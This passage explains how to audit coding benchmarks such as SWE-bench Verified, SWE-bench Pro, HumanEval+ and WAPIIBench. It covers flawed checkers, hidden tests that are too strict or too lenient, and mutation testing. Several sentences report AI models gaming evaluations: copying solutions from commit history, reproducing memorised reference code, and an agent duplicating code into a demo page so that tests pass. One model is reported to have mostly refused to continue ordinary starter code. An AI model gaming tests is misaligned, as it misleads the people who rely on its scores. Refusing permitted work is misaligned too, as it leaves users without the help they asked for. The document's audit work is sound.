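| `if (!names.isEmpty()) return names.iterator().next();` | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| `names.add("Ana"); return names.iterator().next();` | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| `for (String n : names) return n;` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `return names.iterator().next();` | Fail | Fail | Fail |
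| `if (other.hasNext()) return it.next();` | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| `it.hasNext(); return it.next();` | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** |
| `if (it.hasNext()) { it.next(); return it.next(); }` | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** |

Bold marks the wrong verdicts. The original rule is wrong about five of the eight programs and the revised rule about two. To judge those two correctly, the checker would have to follow the program's possible paths and confirm that a successful check comes before *each* call to `next()`. An ordered list of calls doesn't contain that information.

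A checker can have a correct rule and still miss code that breaks it. In another experiment, Amann and colleagues gave the detectors 50 copies of the correct code for each of 64 known misuses, so that they had enough examples to learn the right pattern. The best detector still found only 31 misuses. Two detectors, for instance, compared functions by name alone and couldn't distinguish `getBytes()` from `getBytes("UTF-8")`. ExampleCheck had a similar weakness. According to the draft, it missed 13 faulty posts in a manual check, and in 11 of these the code called the right functions on the wrong objects.

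For some rules, running the code is simpler than analysing it. A test that runs the answer on an empty list would catch the unprotected call to `next()` and accept every valid alternative, including ones the builder hasn't thought of. Testing works well when breaking the rule causes an immediate exception, but less well for a resource leak or a fault that depends on two threads running at the same time.

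### Two judges and a blind sample

Short test programs cover only the cases the builder thought of, so the next step is to look at real model answers. Suppose the builder draws 40 answers that the revised rule flagged and 40 that it passed, all containing a call to `next()`. Two Java programmers separately judge whether each program could call `next()` with no element left and fail as a result. They see the answers in random order, each with its task but without the model's name, the prompt template or the checker's verdict, since a judge who knows that the checker flagged an answer may look harder for a fault.

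In this invented example, both judges find a fault in 28 answers, both find none in 44, and they disagree about eight, with each judge reporting a fault in four of them. They agree on 90% of the answers, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each judge finds a fault in 32 of the 80 answers, or 40%. Two judges who assigned verdicts at random in these proportions would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.79. Amann and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94 for their 230 findings, most of which were clear false alarms. A low kappa usually means that the harm condition in the record is too vague, and the builder should rewrite it before collecting more judgements.

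Suppose the judges discuss the eight disagreements and settle on 32 faulty answers. The rule flagged 28 of these and missed four, all of which call `next()` twice after a single check. The other 12 answers it flagged are false alarms. In seven of them a helper method checks the list first, and in the other five the program has just created the list with fixed names in it.

The builder can now add the fixed lists to the accepted alternatives and have the checker look inside helper methods. Amann and colleagues estimate that following calls between methods might have prevented 14 of their 213 false alarms. After each change, the builder reruns all the short programs, including new ones based on the judges' findings. The builder should measure the final error rates on a fresh sample, because the revised rule will do well on the answers that prompted the revision.

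For the draft, two researchers each spent about 35 hours on 574 posts, or just under four minutes per post. At that rate, checking 80 answers for one rule would take each judge about five hours, and doing the same for a benchmark with 41 rules would take each about 200 hours. A builder who doesn't have that much time should start with the rules that flag the most answers.

### Keeping, narrowing or dropping a rule

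A builder should drop a rule if it isn't based on a real requirement, as with `getKey()` and `getValue()`. The builder should also drop a rule that is based on one if the checker can't distinguish harmful breaches from harmless ones and nobody has time to read the flagged answers. Security scanners, many of which also compare code with patterns, need the same scrutiny.

Narrowing a rule makes sense when breaking it causes harm only in circumstances that the checker can recognise. One of the draft's rules requires code that creates a `SimpleDateFormat`, which turns dates into text, to specify a locale (the language and regional conventions). Without one, Java uses the computer's default, which is often right for dates shown on screen but can cause problems in a file that another program has to read. Of the 16,098 posts that the draft reports as misuse, 7,149 (44%) broke this rule. A benchmark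 could apply the rule only to tasks that ask for a machine-readable date, which the builder can mark in advance.

The example also shows why a benchmark should publish a separate rate for each rule. Readers who don't regard a missing locale as misuse can then exclude that rule. A single total doesn't show how much of the result comes from it.

The revised iterator rule is worth keeping if it makes few errors on the fresh sample. The acceptable number depends on the comparison the benchmark has to support. Suppose a rule wrongly flags 20 of a model's 1,000 answers. This adds two percentage points to the model's misuse rate, which could easily account for a one-point gap between two models, especially if one prefers `isEmpty()` and the other `hasNext()`. The same error rate would matter much less for a 15-point gap.

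### Other ways to grade library calls

People can also grade the calls directly. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* tested models on Python and Java code from GitHub, hiding either a function's name or its arguments and asking the models to fill in the missing part. The researchers then sorted 3,209 mistakes in function names and 3,492 in arguments into four categories: a valid function that doesn't suit the purpose, an invented function or argument, a missing item, and a redundant one.

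Usage patterns rarely catch a call to an unsuitable function. For example, a model might compute absolute values when the program needs the length of a vector. The call follows the library's rules, but a person who understands the code's purpose can see that it is wrong.

Annotators also miss problems, particularly when they see only part of a program. The researchers gave less weight to outdated functions and other problems that depend on the library version or the rest of the project. Because the models filled gaps in existing code, the results also don't show whether they would close a file in a program they wrote from scratch. The study defines misuse as a violation of either the documented contract or "commonly expected usage constraints". The second part again allows frequency to serve as a standard, this time through the annotators' expectations.

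Another approach is to check what a call does. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAPIIBench, which has 395 tasks for four online services, including Google Calendar and Slack. A typical task is to create a calendar with a given name and time zone. The model completes JavaScript code that sends a request to the service. The harness runs the code, intercepts the request before it leaves the computer, and compares its address, method and arguments with a reference.

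This accepts any code that produces the right request, however it is written. WAPIIBench also checks the request against the service's formal specification to distinguish requests the service doesn't allow from valid requests that do something other than the task. Maninger and colleagues point out that static analysis can detect only the disallowed requests, because it doesn't take the task into account.

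The comparison works only if each task has a single correct request. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the tasks and references, and the researchers checked all 395 by hand and corrected 58. Even so, a request that stated an optional setting's default value would differ from a reference that left it out, although the service would treat both the same way. The benchmark also doesn't test how the program handles the service's reply, and its automatic checks miss restrictions that appear only in the specification's ordinary text.

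The answer format affected these scores too. GPT-4o produced the correct request in 60% of tasks when it had to choose the address itself, and in 77% when the prompt supplied it. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score rose from 0% to 37%. That model had mostly refused to continue the shorter starter code, so we can infer little from its 0% score about how well it knows the services.

A builder can apply the same idea to some of the Java rules. The harness could run the answer and count the files still open when the function returns, instead of looking for a call to `close()`. This check would accept any way of closing a file, but it would miss a leak that occurs only after an error, unless a test triggers that error.

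## Checking hidden tests for demands the prompt never made

Tests that run a program can accept solutions that no usage pattern covers, as long as they check only what the prompt asked for. A test can also require things the prompt never mentions, such as a particular name for a helper function, the exact wording of an error message or an extra feature. Such tests are common in SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it, because programmers wrote them to check their own code.

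### How a code change becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects report a bug or request a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, which usually includes new or edited tests. Each task uses the project as it stood before the change, with the text of the issue as the prompt. The programmer's change is the reference solution, and its tests are the hidden tests. A model's solution passes if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

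This produces realistic tasks that already have tests. But the programmer wrote the tests and the solution together, so a test may call a function that the solution introduced. That caused no problem in the original project because the tests only had to work with that one solution.

Project members also settle details while discussing a pull request, and the model doesn't see that discussion. The issue for scikit-learn-14520 describes a function that ignores its `copy` parameter. The developers decided to phase the parameter out, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning that matches the reference solution's wording exactly, including two version numbers. A model that made the parameter work would fail the test, although the issue doesn't rule out that fix.

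OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this example and describes how the company tried to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if even one reviewer gave a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the remaining 540 or so.

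### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

Even this strict filter missed many faults. By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

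| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overly strict tests | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests of behaviour the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

(The audit calls overly strict tests "narrow" and tests of unmentioned behaviour "wide". OpenAI now describes the second problem as an underspecified prompt, meaning one that leaves out required behaviour that nobody could reasonably infer.)

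The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks the engineers reviewed, which were chosen because they are hard. As with the 114 tasks that six models failed, choosing hard tasks raises the share of faulty ones. If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the 500-task benchmark is faulty. The true rate is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are also faulty. o3 passed those tasks consistently, but their tests could still reject a correct solution written differently.

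In its summary, OpenAI also describes all 59.4% as having tests that reject correct solutions, but the audit doesn't explain what was wrong with the seven tasks in the "other" group. Without them, the share is 54.3%.

### A missing name and two missing issues

The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The issue points out that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what type of value a variable holds, and asks for the types to appear in the diagram. The reference solution does this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function at the top of the file:

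```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, or in an existing one, Python stops at this line with an import error. The tests below it never run, so the model fails before any test checks its diagram.

In sympy-18199, the missing information is about behaviour. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x where xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, for which the function didn't return the solution x = 0. This is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

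The pull request fixed the missing zero along with two other issues, and its notes mention new support for composite moduli, which are values of p that aren't prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the prompt describes only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

These tasks need different repairs. A model that fails pylint-4551 may have solved the whole problem but used a different name, so the builder can state the name in the prompt or stop testing for it. A model that fails sympy-18199 has left two problems unsolved because the prompt didn't mention them. The builder has to add those problems to the prompt or remove their tests.

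*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared the issue with the pull request for all 500 tasks in Verified and found some mismatch in 68 (13.6%). In 12 tasks, the pull request resolved several issues but the prompt contained only one. In 30 of the 68, the reference solution itself was incomplete or introduced a bug. The paper counted only one task whose tests required exact text missing from the issue, while OpenAI counted 49 with overly strict tests. The paper's categories partly explain the gap, because none of them clearly covers tests that require a particular name for a helper function.

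*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's prompt and tests and judge whether a reasonable, correct solution could fail. It flagged the 117 of 500 tasks (23%) for which both models answered yes. On average, 31% of the benchmark's top 30 leaderboard submissions solved a flagged task, while 88% solved an unflagged one. Flagged tasks tended to be harder anyway, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

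### Remembered names

A model can pass an overly strict test if its training data included the project's later code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, from the web framework Django, where the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the possibility that the code it was given might be older. It then implemented the parameter.

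This is weaker than memorising the solution, since Django's release notes are public and many programmers have read them, but it has the same effect on the score.

OpenAI then looked for stronger signs of memorization. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches. Each of the three sometimes reproduced part of a reference solution or the exact wording of a task description. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact code change for one Django task from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5 had the reference solutions and could have revealed answers, but OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The audit gives no estimate of how many points memorization adds to a score.

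Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of hidden names on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded tasks. In 25 of them, a test depended on a name or file path that the prompt neither stated nor implied. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

Those parts might also have been harder to write, so Ding took the correct reference code and withheld a single hidden name. The tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases, so a wrong name alone is enough to fail correct code. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of the agents largely unchanged, but the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names.

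### SWE-bench Pro's stated requirements

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent these failures by telling the model what the tests need. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. Each prompt has a problem statement written like an issue and a list of requirements, which people wrote with the tests and the reference solution at hand. If the solution adds new functions or classes, an interface section gives their names, locations, inputs and outputs. According to Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark, experts clarify underspecified issues instead of discarding them, as OpenAI did for Verified.

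One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. The problem statement describes adding Google Books as a fallback source of book information, which a programmer could do in many ways. The interface section therefore specifies a function called `stage_from_google_books` in the file `scripts/affiliate_server.py`, which takes a book's ISBN and returns true or false. One of the requirements is to log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several results. Because the interface section gives the function's name, a test can fairly call it by that name.

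Removing the requirements and interfaces reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. Such tests probably explain much of it, especially where they call new functions. But the requirements also break the job into steps and specify which files to change, and Zi and colleagues found that this kind of detail can raise scores even when the model already has the function's name. Testing the models with the interface section but not the requirements would help separate the two effects.

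### The July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch from Verified to Pro. In July, it published an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, mainly in four ways:

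| Fault | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Correct code fails because it differs in an unmentioned detail |
| Underspecified prompt | Code that does everything the prompt asks fails |
| Low-coverage test | Incomplete code passes |
| Misleading prompt | Code that follows the prompt fails |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from Open Library that asked for one space when the hidden test required two. Stating requirements in a prompt helps only if someone checks them against the tests.

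A model can pass a "broken" task. The best score on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, so that model failed 19.7% of them. Even if every task it failed was broken, it must also have passed broken tasks making up another 8% to 14% of the 731, depending on which review one uses. Low-coverage tests, remembered code and lucky choices of name could all explain such passes. Adding 30 points to a model's score would therefore be wrong, as would treating 70% as the highest score a model could reach without cheating.

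The 30% could be too low, because the engineers reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks, leaving 445 unchecked. The filter relied partly on failed attempts, so it may have missed tasks whose tests let wrong code through. The figure could also be too high, because reviewers who see only suspicious tasks may call some sound ones broken. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often this happens. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out, OpenAI published its findings but no labels for individual tasks.

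OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and named no replacement. According to The Decoder, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history.

An independent audit used Claude to analyse 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks and found similar problems and some different ones. Many tests were too lenient. For example, in a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address.

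A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has a hidden test that requires wrong behaviour. The project had a bug that made the operator "is not one of" work like "is one of". The test applies "is not one of" to 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, and passes only if the result is "false", even though 3 is not in the list. The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old test, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

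The same audit found that the stated requirements often go far beyond what the tests check. These extra details can make a task easier by giving away the design. A model that ignores an untested requirement also gets the same grade as one that follows it.

Several people have tried to repair Pro. Its developers removed some outdated or unintended tests on 9 February 2026, before OpenAI's July audit, according to the news section of the benchmark's code repository, *SWE bench Pro os*. Aggarwal and Hu describe a later version by other researchers, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which collects 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revises 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too strict. Dan and colleagues produced another repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. Scores from these versions are not comparable with scores on the original 731 tasks, despite the similar names.

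### What a good engineer could infer

Some unstated requirements are fair. Real issues are often incomplete, and good engineers fill the gaps by reading the surrounding code. If every exporter in a project has a method called `to_dict`, a new exporter should probably have one too. Stating this in the prompt would remove the test of whether the model checked the existing exporters.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is based on this argument. Its instructions read like ordinary messages between colleagues, and its tests can check important conventions that the instructions leave out. The website shows Pro's Google Books prompt, which has 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols, as an example of over-specification. Snorkel AI has an agent write tests that adapt to each submitted solution, so that the tests don't depend on particular names. This could prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551,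 but two solutions may be graded with different tests, and the agent can make mistakes.

A project's conventions justify a hidden requirement only if they lead to it. In two Django tasks that Aggarwal and Hu describe, following the conventions makes a solution fail. In one of them, django-16667, a date field crashes when someone submits a very large year. The field returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, so a careful engineer might do the same here, but the test requires the text "0-0-0".

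The task in django-11790 is to restore the maximum username length to the HTML of a login form. One submission stored the length as the text "255", as Django's own text fields do, and produced the same HTML as the reference solution. It failed because the test requires the number 255.

The defence also fails for pylint-4551, because an engineer could read all the surrounding code and still have no particular reason to choose the name `get_annotation`.

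Someone with access to the project therefore has to decide what can be inferred. OpenAI gave the agents in its July audit the code for this purpose, whereas Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the prompt and the tests, so some of their flags may concern details that nearby code would settle. Wang and colleagues used the original discussion. They counted an issue as incomplete if a maintainer had asked for missing information, since a model can hardly be expected to work out what an expert on the project could not. Such a request is a useful sign, but its absence proves little, because the maintainer may have known the answer from an earlier conversation.

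Independent solutions can also help show whether an unstated detail was a natural choice. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that had satisfied all three of OpenAI's original reviewers and that nearly all the top submissions passed. The unstated details in those tasks may have been natural choices, or the models may have remembered them. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among programmers who have never seen the project's later versions.

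Benchmarks with newly written prompts still need this check. *TestJack* (2026) found unclear requirements in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, although the benchmark's developers wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. In one of these tasks, the official tests happen to accept both readings of the prompt. An ambiguity causes false rejections only when the tests accept just one reading.

### Listing what the tests require

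To check a task, the builder reads the hidden tests line by line and lists every name they import or call, every value they compare and every behaviour they trigger. The list should also include the calls supported by any stand-ins for real objects, such as the one for `open` in the file-reading example.

The builder then marks each requirement as stated, inferable or neither. For a stated requirement, the builder cites the sentence in the prompt, and for an inferable one, the part of the existing code that settles it. If a requirement seems to be neither, the builder describes a reasonable, correct solution that would violate it, as Aggarwal and Hu asked their judges to do. If nobody can think of one, the requirement probably does no harm.

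For some of the tasks above, the list would include these entries:

| Task | What the tests require | Mark | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| sympy-18199 | Returning the root 0 | Stated | None |
| sympy-18199 | Fixing two other issues | Neither | Add the issues to the prompt |
| pylint-4551 | A function called `get_annotation` | Neither | State the name or test the diagram |
| django-16667 | No crash with a very large year | Stated | None |
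| django-16667 | The return value "0-0-0" | Neither | Also accept the submitted values |
| django-11790 | The length stored as a number | Neither | Check the HTML |
| flipt | The wrong answer for "is not one of" | Neither | Correct the test or drop the task |

One unfair requirement spoils a task, because a solution must pass every test. Whether a requirement is "inferable" is a matter of judgement, so two people should independently mark at least a sample of tasks, as with usage patterns.

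Language models can do much of the first pass. Aggarwal and Hu tested their two judges on 206 tasks they hadn't used to develop the judges' instructions. The judges flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human reviews had identified as overly strict and 4% of those known to be fine. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the fine tasks, so requiring both judges to agree reduced false flags. Judging all the tasks in Verified and Pro, plus the extra validation tasks, cost $94. However, these error rates come from clear cases, and none of the tasks known to be fine came from Pro. The judges flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks, but nobody knows how many of those flags are wrong.

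Ding's more limited program searches tests in five programming languages for names, paths and fixed values that the prompt doesn't supply. On held-out data, 89.2% of the problems it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of the problems present. Such a program can detect that a prompt omits `get_annotation`, but a person or a language model still has to notice that a test covers two extra issues.

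### Repairing the prompt, loosening the test or dropping the task

When hidden tests require a name that the prompt never gave, the safest repair is to add the missing information to the prompt, because this doesn't weaken the tests. The builder should add only what the tests need. For pylint-4551, that means the function's name, file, inputs and output, without an explanation of how to read a type hint. Even this gives the model a small hint about the design, so scores from before and after the change need separate labels.

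Loosening the test is better when the requirement has no value of its own, such as the exact wording of an error message or how a form stores the number 255. However, a looser test may also accept wrong code.

Aggarwal and Hu measured both effects on Verified. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests of 108 flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 solutions, from the top 30 submissions, that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Rewritten tests were valid if the original code failed them and the reference solution and previously passing solutions passed them. Claude produced valid tests for 93 tasks and left the other 15 unchanged because it classified their tests as matching the prompt. In total, 61% of the regraded solutions passed.

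Some of these solutions may have passed only because the tests were weaker. As a control, the researchers forced Claude to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the solutions that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the solutions the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

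Loosening a test can make it accept wrong solutions, as pylint-4661 shows. The issue is a request to store pylint's data under `~/.local/share`, but the original test requires the cache directory, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it. The new test accepts almost any absolute path that contains the name "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, though nothing in the issue suggests using that path. If all the regraded passes counted, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit. Before adopting a loosened test, a benchmark builder should also confirm that plausible wrong solutions still fail it.

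Dropping a task makes sense if its tests check nothing the prompt asks for, or if repairing it would mean writing a new task. But dropping every flagged task would make the benchmark much easier. In Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 13% of the tasks that reviewers estimated would take under 15 minutes and 58% of those they estimated would take more than an hour. Removing the flagged tasks would leave only 19 of the 45 longest ones, so a builder with limited time should repair the long tasks first.

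Whoever repairs the benchmark should publish the list of requirements and marks with it, in line with Ganhotra's call for an audit trail behind every leaderboard. Anyone who disagrees that a name could be inferred can then exclude that task and recalculate the scores.

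## Checking that the tests catch wrong code

Tests often let wrong code through, even when nobody has loosened them. A benchmark builder therefore has to measure how well the tests catch it, and measure again after every repair.

### A fault that two tests miss

One HumanEval problem asks for a function `rounded_avg(n, m)` that averages the integers from n through m, rounds the result and returns it in binary. If n is greater than m, the function should return −1. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, use essentially this wrong answer as an example:

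```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n, m + 1):
        total += i
    return bin(round(total / (m - n + 1)))
```

Suppose the suite has two tests, which expect `'0b11'` for n = 1 and m = 5, and `'0b1010'` for n = 7 and m = 13. The program passes both, although it never checks whether n is greater than m. It returns `'0b0'` for n = 7 and m = 5, and crashes with a division by zero for n = 6 and m = 5.

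Programmers often judge a test suite by its statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests run. Either of these tests alone runs every statement, so coverage is 100%. Coverage can't reveal the fault because the fault is a missing line.

The builder can find this gap by checking that each requirement in the prompt has a test. Tambon and colleagues automate this check with a language model. Tests generated with its guidance exposed 49% of the faults in their HumanEval programs and 57% of those in LiveCodeBench, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage.

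Loosening a test can also let wrong code pass. The prompt for `rounded_avg` doesn't mention the prefix `0b`, so a benchmark builder might want to accept `'11'` as well as `'0b11'`. A test that accepts any text ending in "11" would accept both, but it would also accept `'0b1111'`, the answer from a program that adds up the numbers without dividing. A test that converts the text to a number first, with `int(answer, 2) == 3`, accepts both correct forms and rejects the sum.

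### Adding tests to HumanEval

EvalPlus, introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), was an early large-scale attempt to fix thin test suites. A language model wrote some inputs for each HumanEval problem, and software then varied them, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. A program passes if its outputs match the reference solution's.

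The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 764 extra tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. Adding tests cannot raise the score of a fixed set of programs, and these tests exposed a significant number of wrong ones. *Discriminating Human-authored from ChatGPT-Generated Code Via Discernable Feature Analysis* (2023) notes that the evaluation covered 14 models, including GPT-4. Most of the extra tests were redundant, since a version 47 times smaller was about as effective.

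Comparing outputs with a reference solution works only if the reference is right. Siddeeq and colleagues report that the EvalPlus researchers also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems.

### Comparing passing solutions with the reference

SWE-bench's harness grades a solution by running only the test files that the original programmer changed, a gap that is easy to close by running the project's other tests too. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the tests on 877 passing SWE-bench Verified solutions from three agents. Sixty-eight of the solutions (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passes. Counting them as failures lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

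The researchers then built PatchDiff to look for faults that no existing test covers. It identifies the functions that a change affects, then gives GPT-4o mini the agent's solution and the reference and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to discard tests that fail at random. The tests showed that 260 of the 877 solutions (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference.

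One of them concerns SymPy, a mathematics library. When its `evaluate` setting was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The reference solution corrects the check. The agent's solution skips the check whenever the setting is off, so it also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. The original tests didn't include such a point, but PatchDiff's test did.

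But a solution can behave differently from the reference without being wrong. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 solutions and judged 22 to be wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because an issue rarely specifies what should happen for every input. The reference may also contain changes unrelated to the issue.

Sometimes the reference solution seems to be wrong. Another SymPy task involves printing the comma that Python requires in a one-element tuple, such as `(1,)`. Judging by the code in the paper, the reference adds a comma to every tuple, so an empty one becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The agent's solution correctly produces `()`. A benchmark that counted every difference from the reference as an error would wrongly fail the agent's solution.

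Wang, Pradel and Liu combine the results of both experiments and estimate that 11% of the passing solutions are wrong, which inflates the scores by about six points. The 11% includes only the solutions they were certain were wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

### What extra tests did to the leaderboard

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds tests to the benchmark itself, so every later submission has to pass them. GPT-4o wrote the new tests for SWE-bench Verified and the 300-task SWE-bench Lite. If a solution had passed the original tests but got a different result from the reference solution on a new test, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

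In a task from seaborn, a plotting library, a function has to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test has missing values in both x and y. One agent's program removes them from x and y separately, then raises an error if the resulting lengths differ. It passes the original test but fails when only x has a missing value.

UTBoost found weak tests in 36 tasks, some of which belong to both Lite and Verified. Of the solutions that passed the original tests for those tasks, 28.4% in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. These percentages leave out all the tasks in which UTBoost found no problem, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmarks.

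Yu and colleagues also repaired the part of the harness that reads the test results. It had misread log entries that were split across two lines, and in one Django task it had recorded the remark "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. The new tests and this repair together exposed 345 wrong passes, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. The corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, but after the corrections both had 53.6%.

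Most of the leading agents on Verified lost only about one point, much less than the six points in the PatchDiff study. The PatchDiff estimate includes failures in the project's other tests and extrapolates from a sample, whereas UTBoost counts only solutions that failed the improved grading. Both studies used agents from 2024 or early 2025, so neither figure applies directly to current models.

### Planting faults in the reference solution

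These methods need a collection of model answers. Mutation testing can measure a suite before any model has attempted the task. The builder makes many copies of the reference solution, plants one small fault in each, and counts how many of these faulty copies, called mutants, the tests reject. Suppose this is the reference for `rounded_avg`:

```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    if n > m:
        return -1
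    return bin(round((n + m) / 2))
```

The suite now has a third test, which expects −1 for 7 and 5. Five possible mutants give these results:

| Planted change | Do the tests catch it? | Input that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| `return -1` becomes `return 1` | Yes | 7 and 5 |
| `n + m` becomes `n - m` | Yes | 1 and 5 |
| `n > m` becomes `n >= m` | No | 4 and 4 |
| `round` becomes `int` | No | 1 and 2 |
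| `n > m` becomes `m < n` | No | None |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch, here two out of five, or 40%. The last mutant is equivalent to the original, so no test could catch it. The tests also missed the third and fourth mutants, and the builder should add tests that catch them.

A new test can easily be too strict. The prompt doesn't specify a rounding rule, so a test that averages 2 and 3 would reject some correct programs, because Python rounds 2.5 to 2 and many people round it to 3. To test the rounding, the builder should use 1 and 2, whose average of 1.5 rounds to 2 under both of the usual rules.

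Siddeeq and colleagues applied mutation testing to CodeAssay, their benchmark of 185 Python tasks. The tests cover 98.5% of the statements in the reference solutions but caught only 82.6% of 4,008 mutants. The hidden tests alone caught 74.8%. The researchers didn't remove equivalent mutants, so the true rates are somewhat higher.

Planted faults can also show which part of a model's answer the tests exercise. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had agents rebuild a table component as a reusable library, and 222 tests checked the library through a demo page. An agent running GPT-5.5 passed them all. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the agent had put a second copy of that code in the demo page. The same change to a library built by an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

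### Regrading the same programs after an audit

CodeAssay's developers corrected both kinds of error. A researcher who hadn't written the tasks tried to break each reference solution and to write wrong programs that would pass the task's tests. In the first batch of 138 tasks, wrong programs passed the tests for 59. The tests for 28 tasks, some of them among the 59, checked behaviour that the description didn't mention, and seven reference solutions failed or contradicted their own tests.

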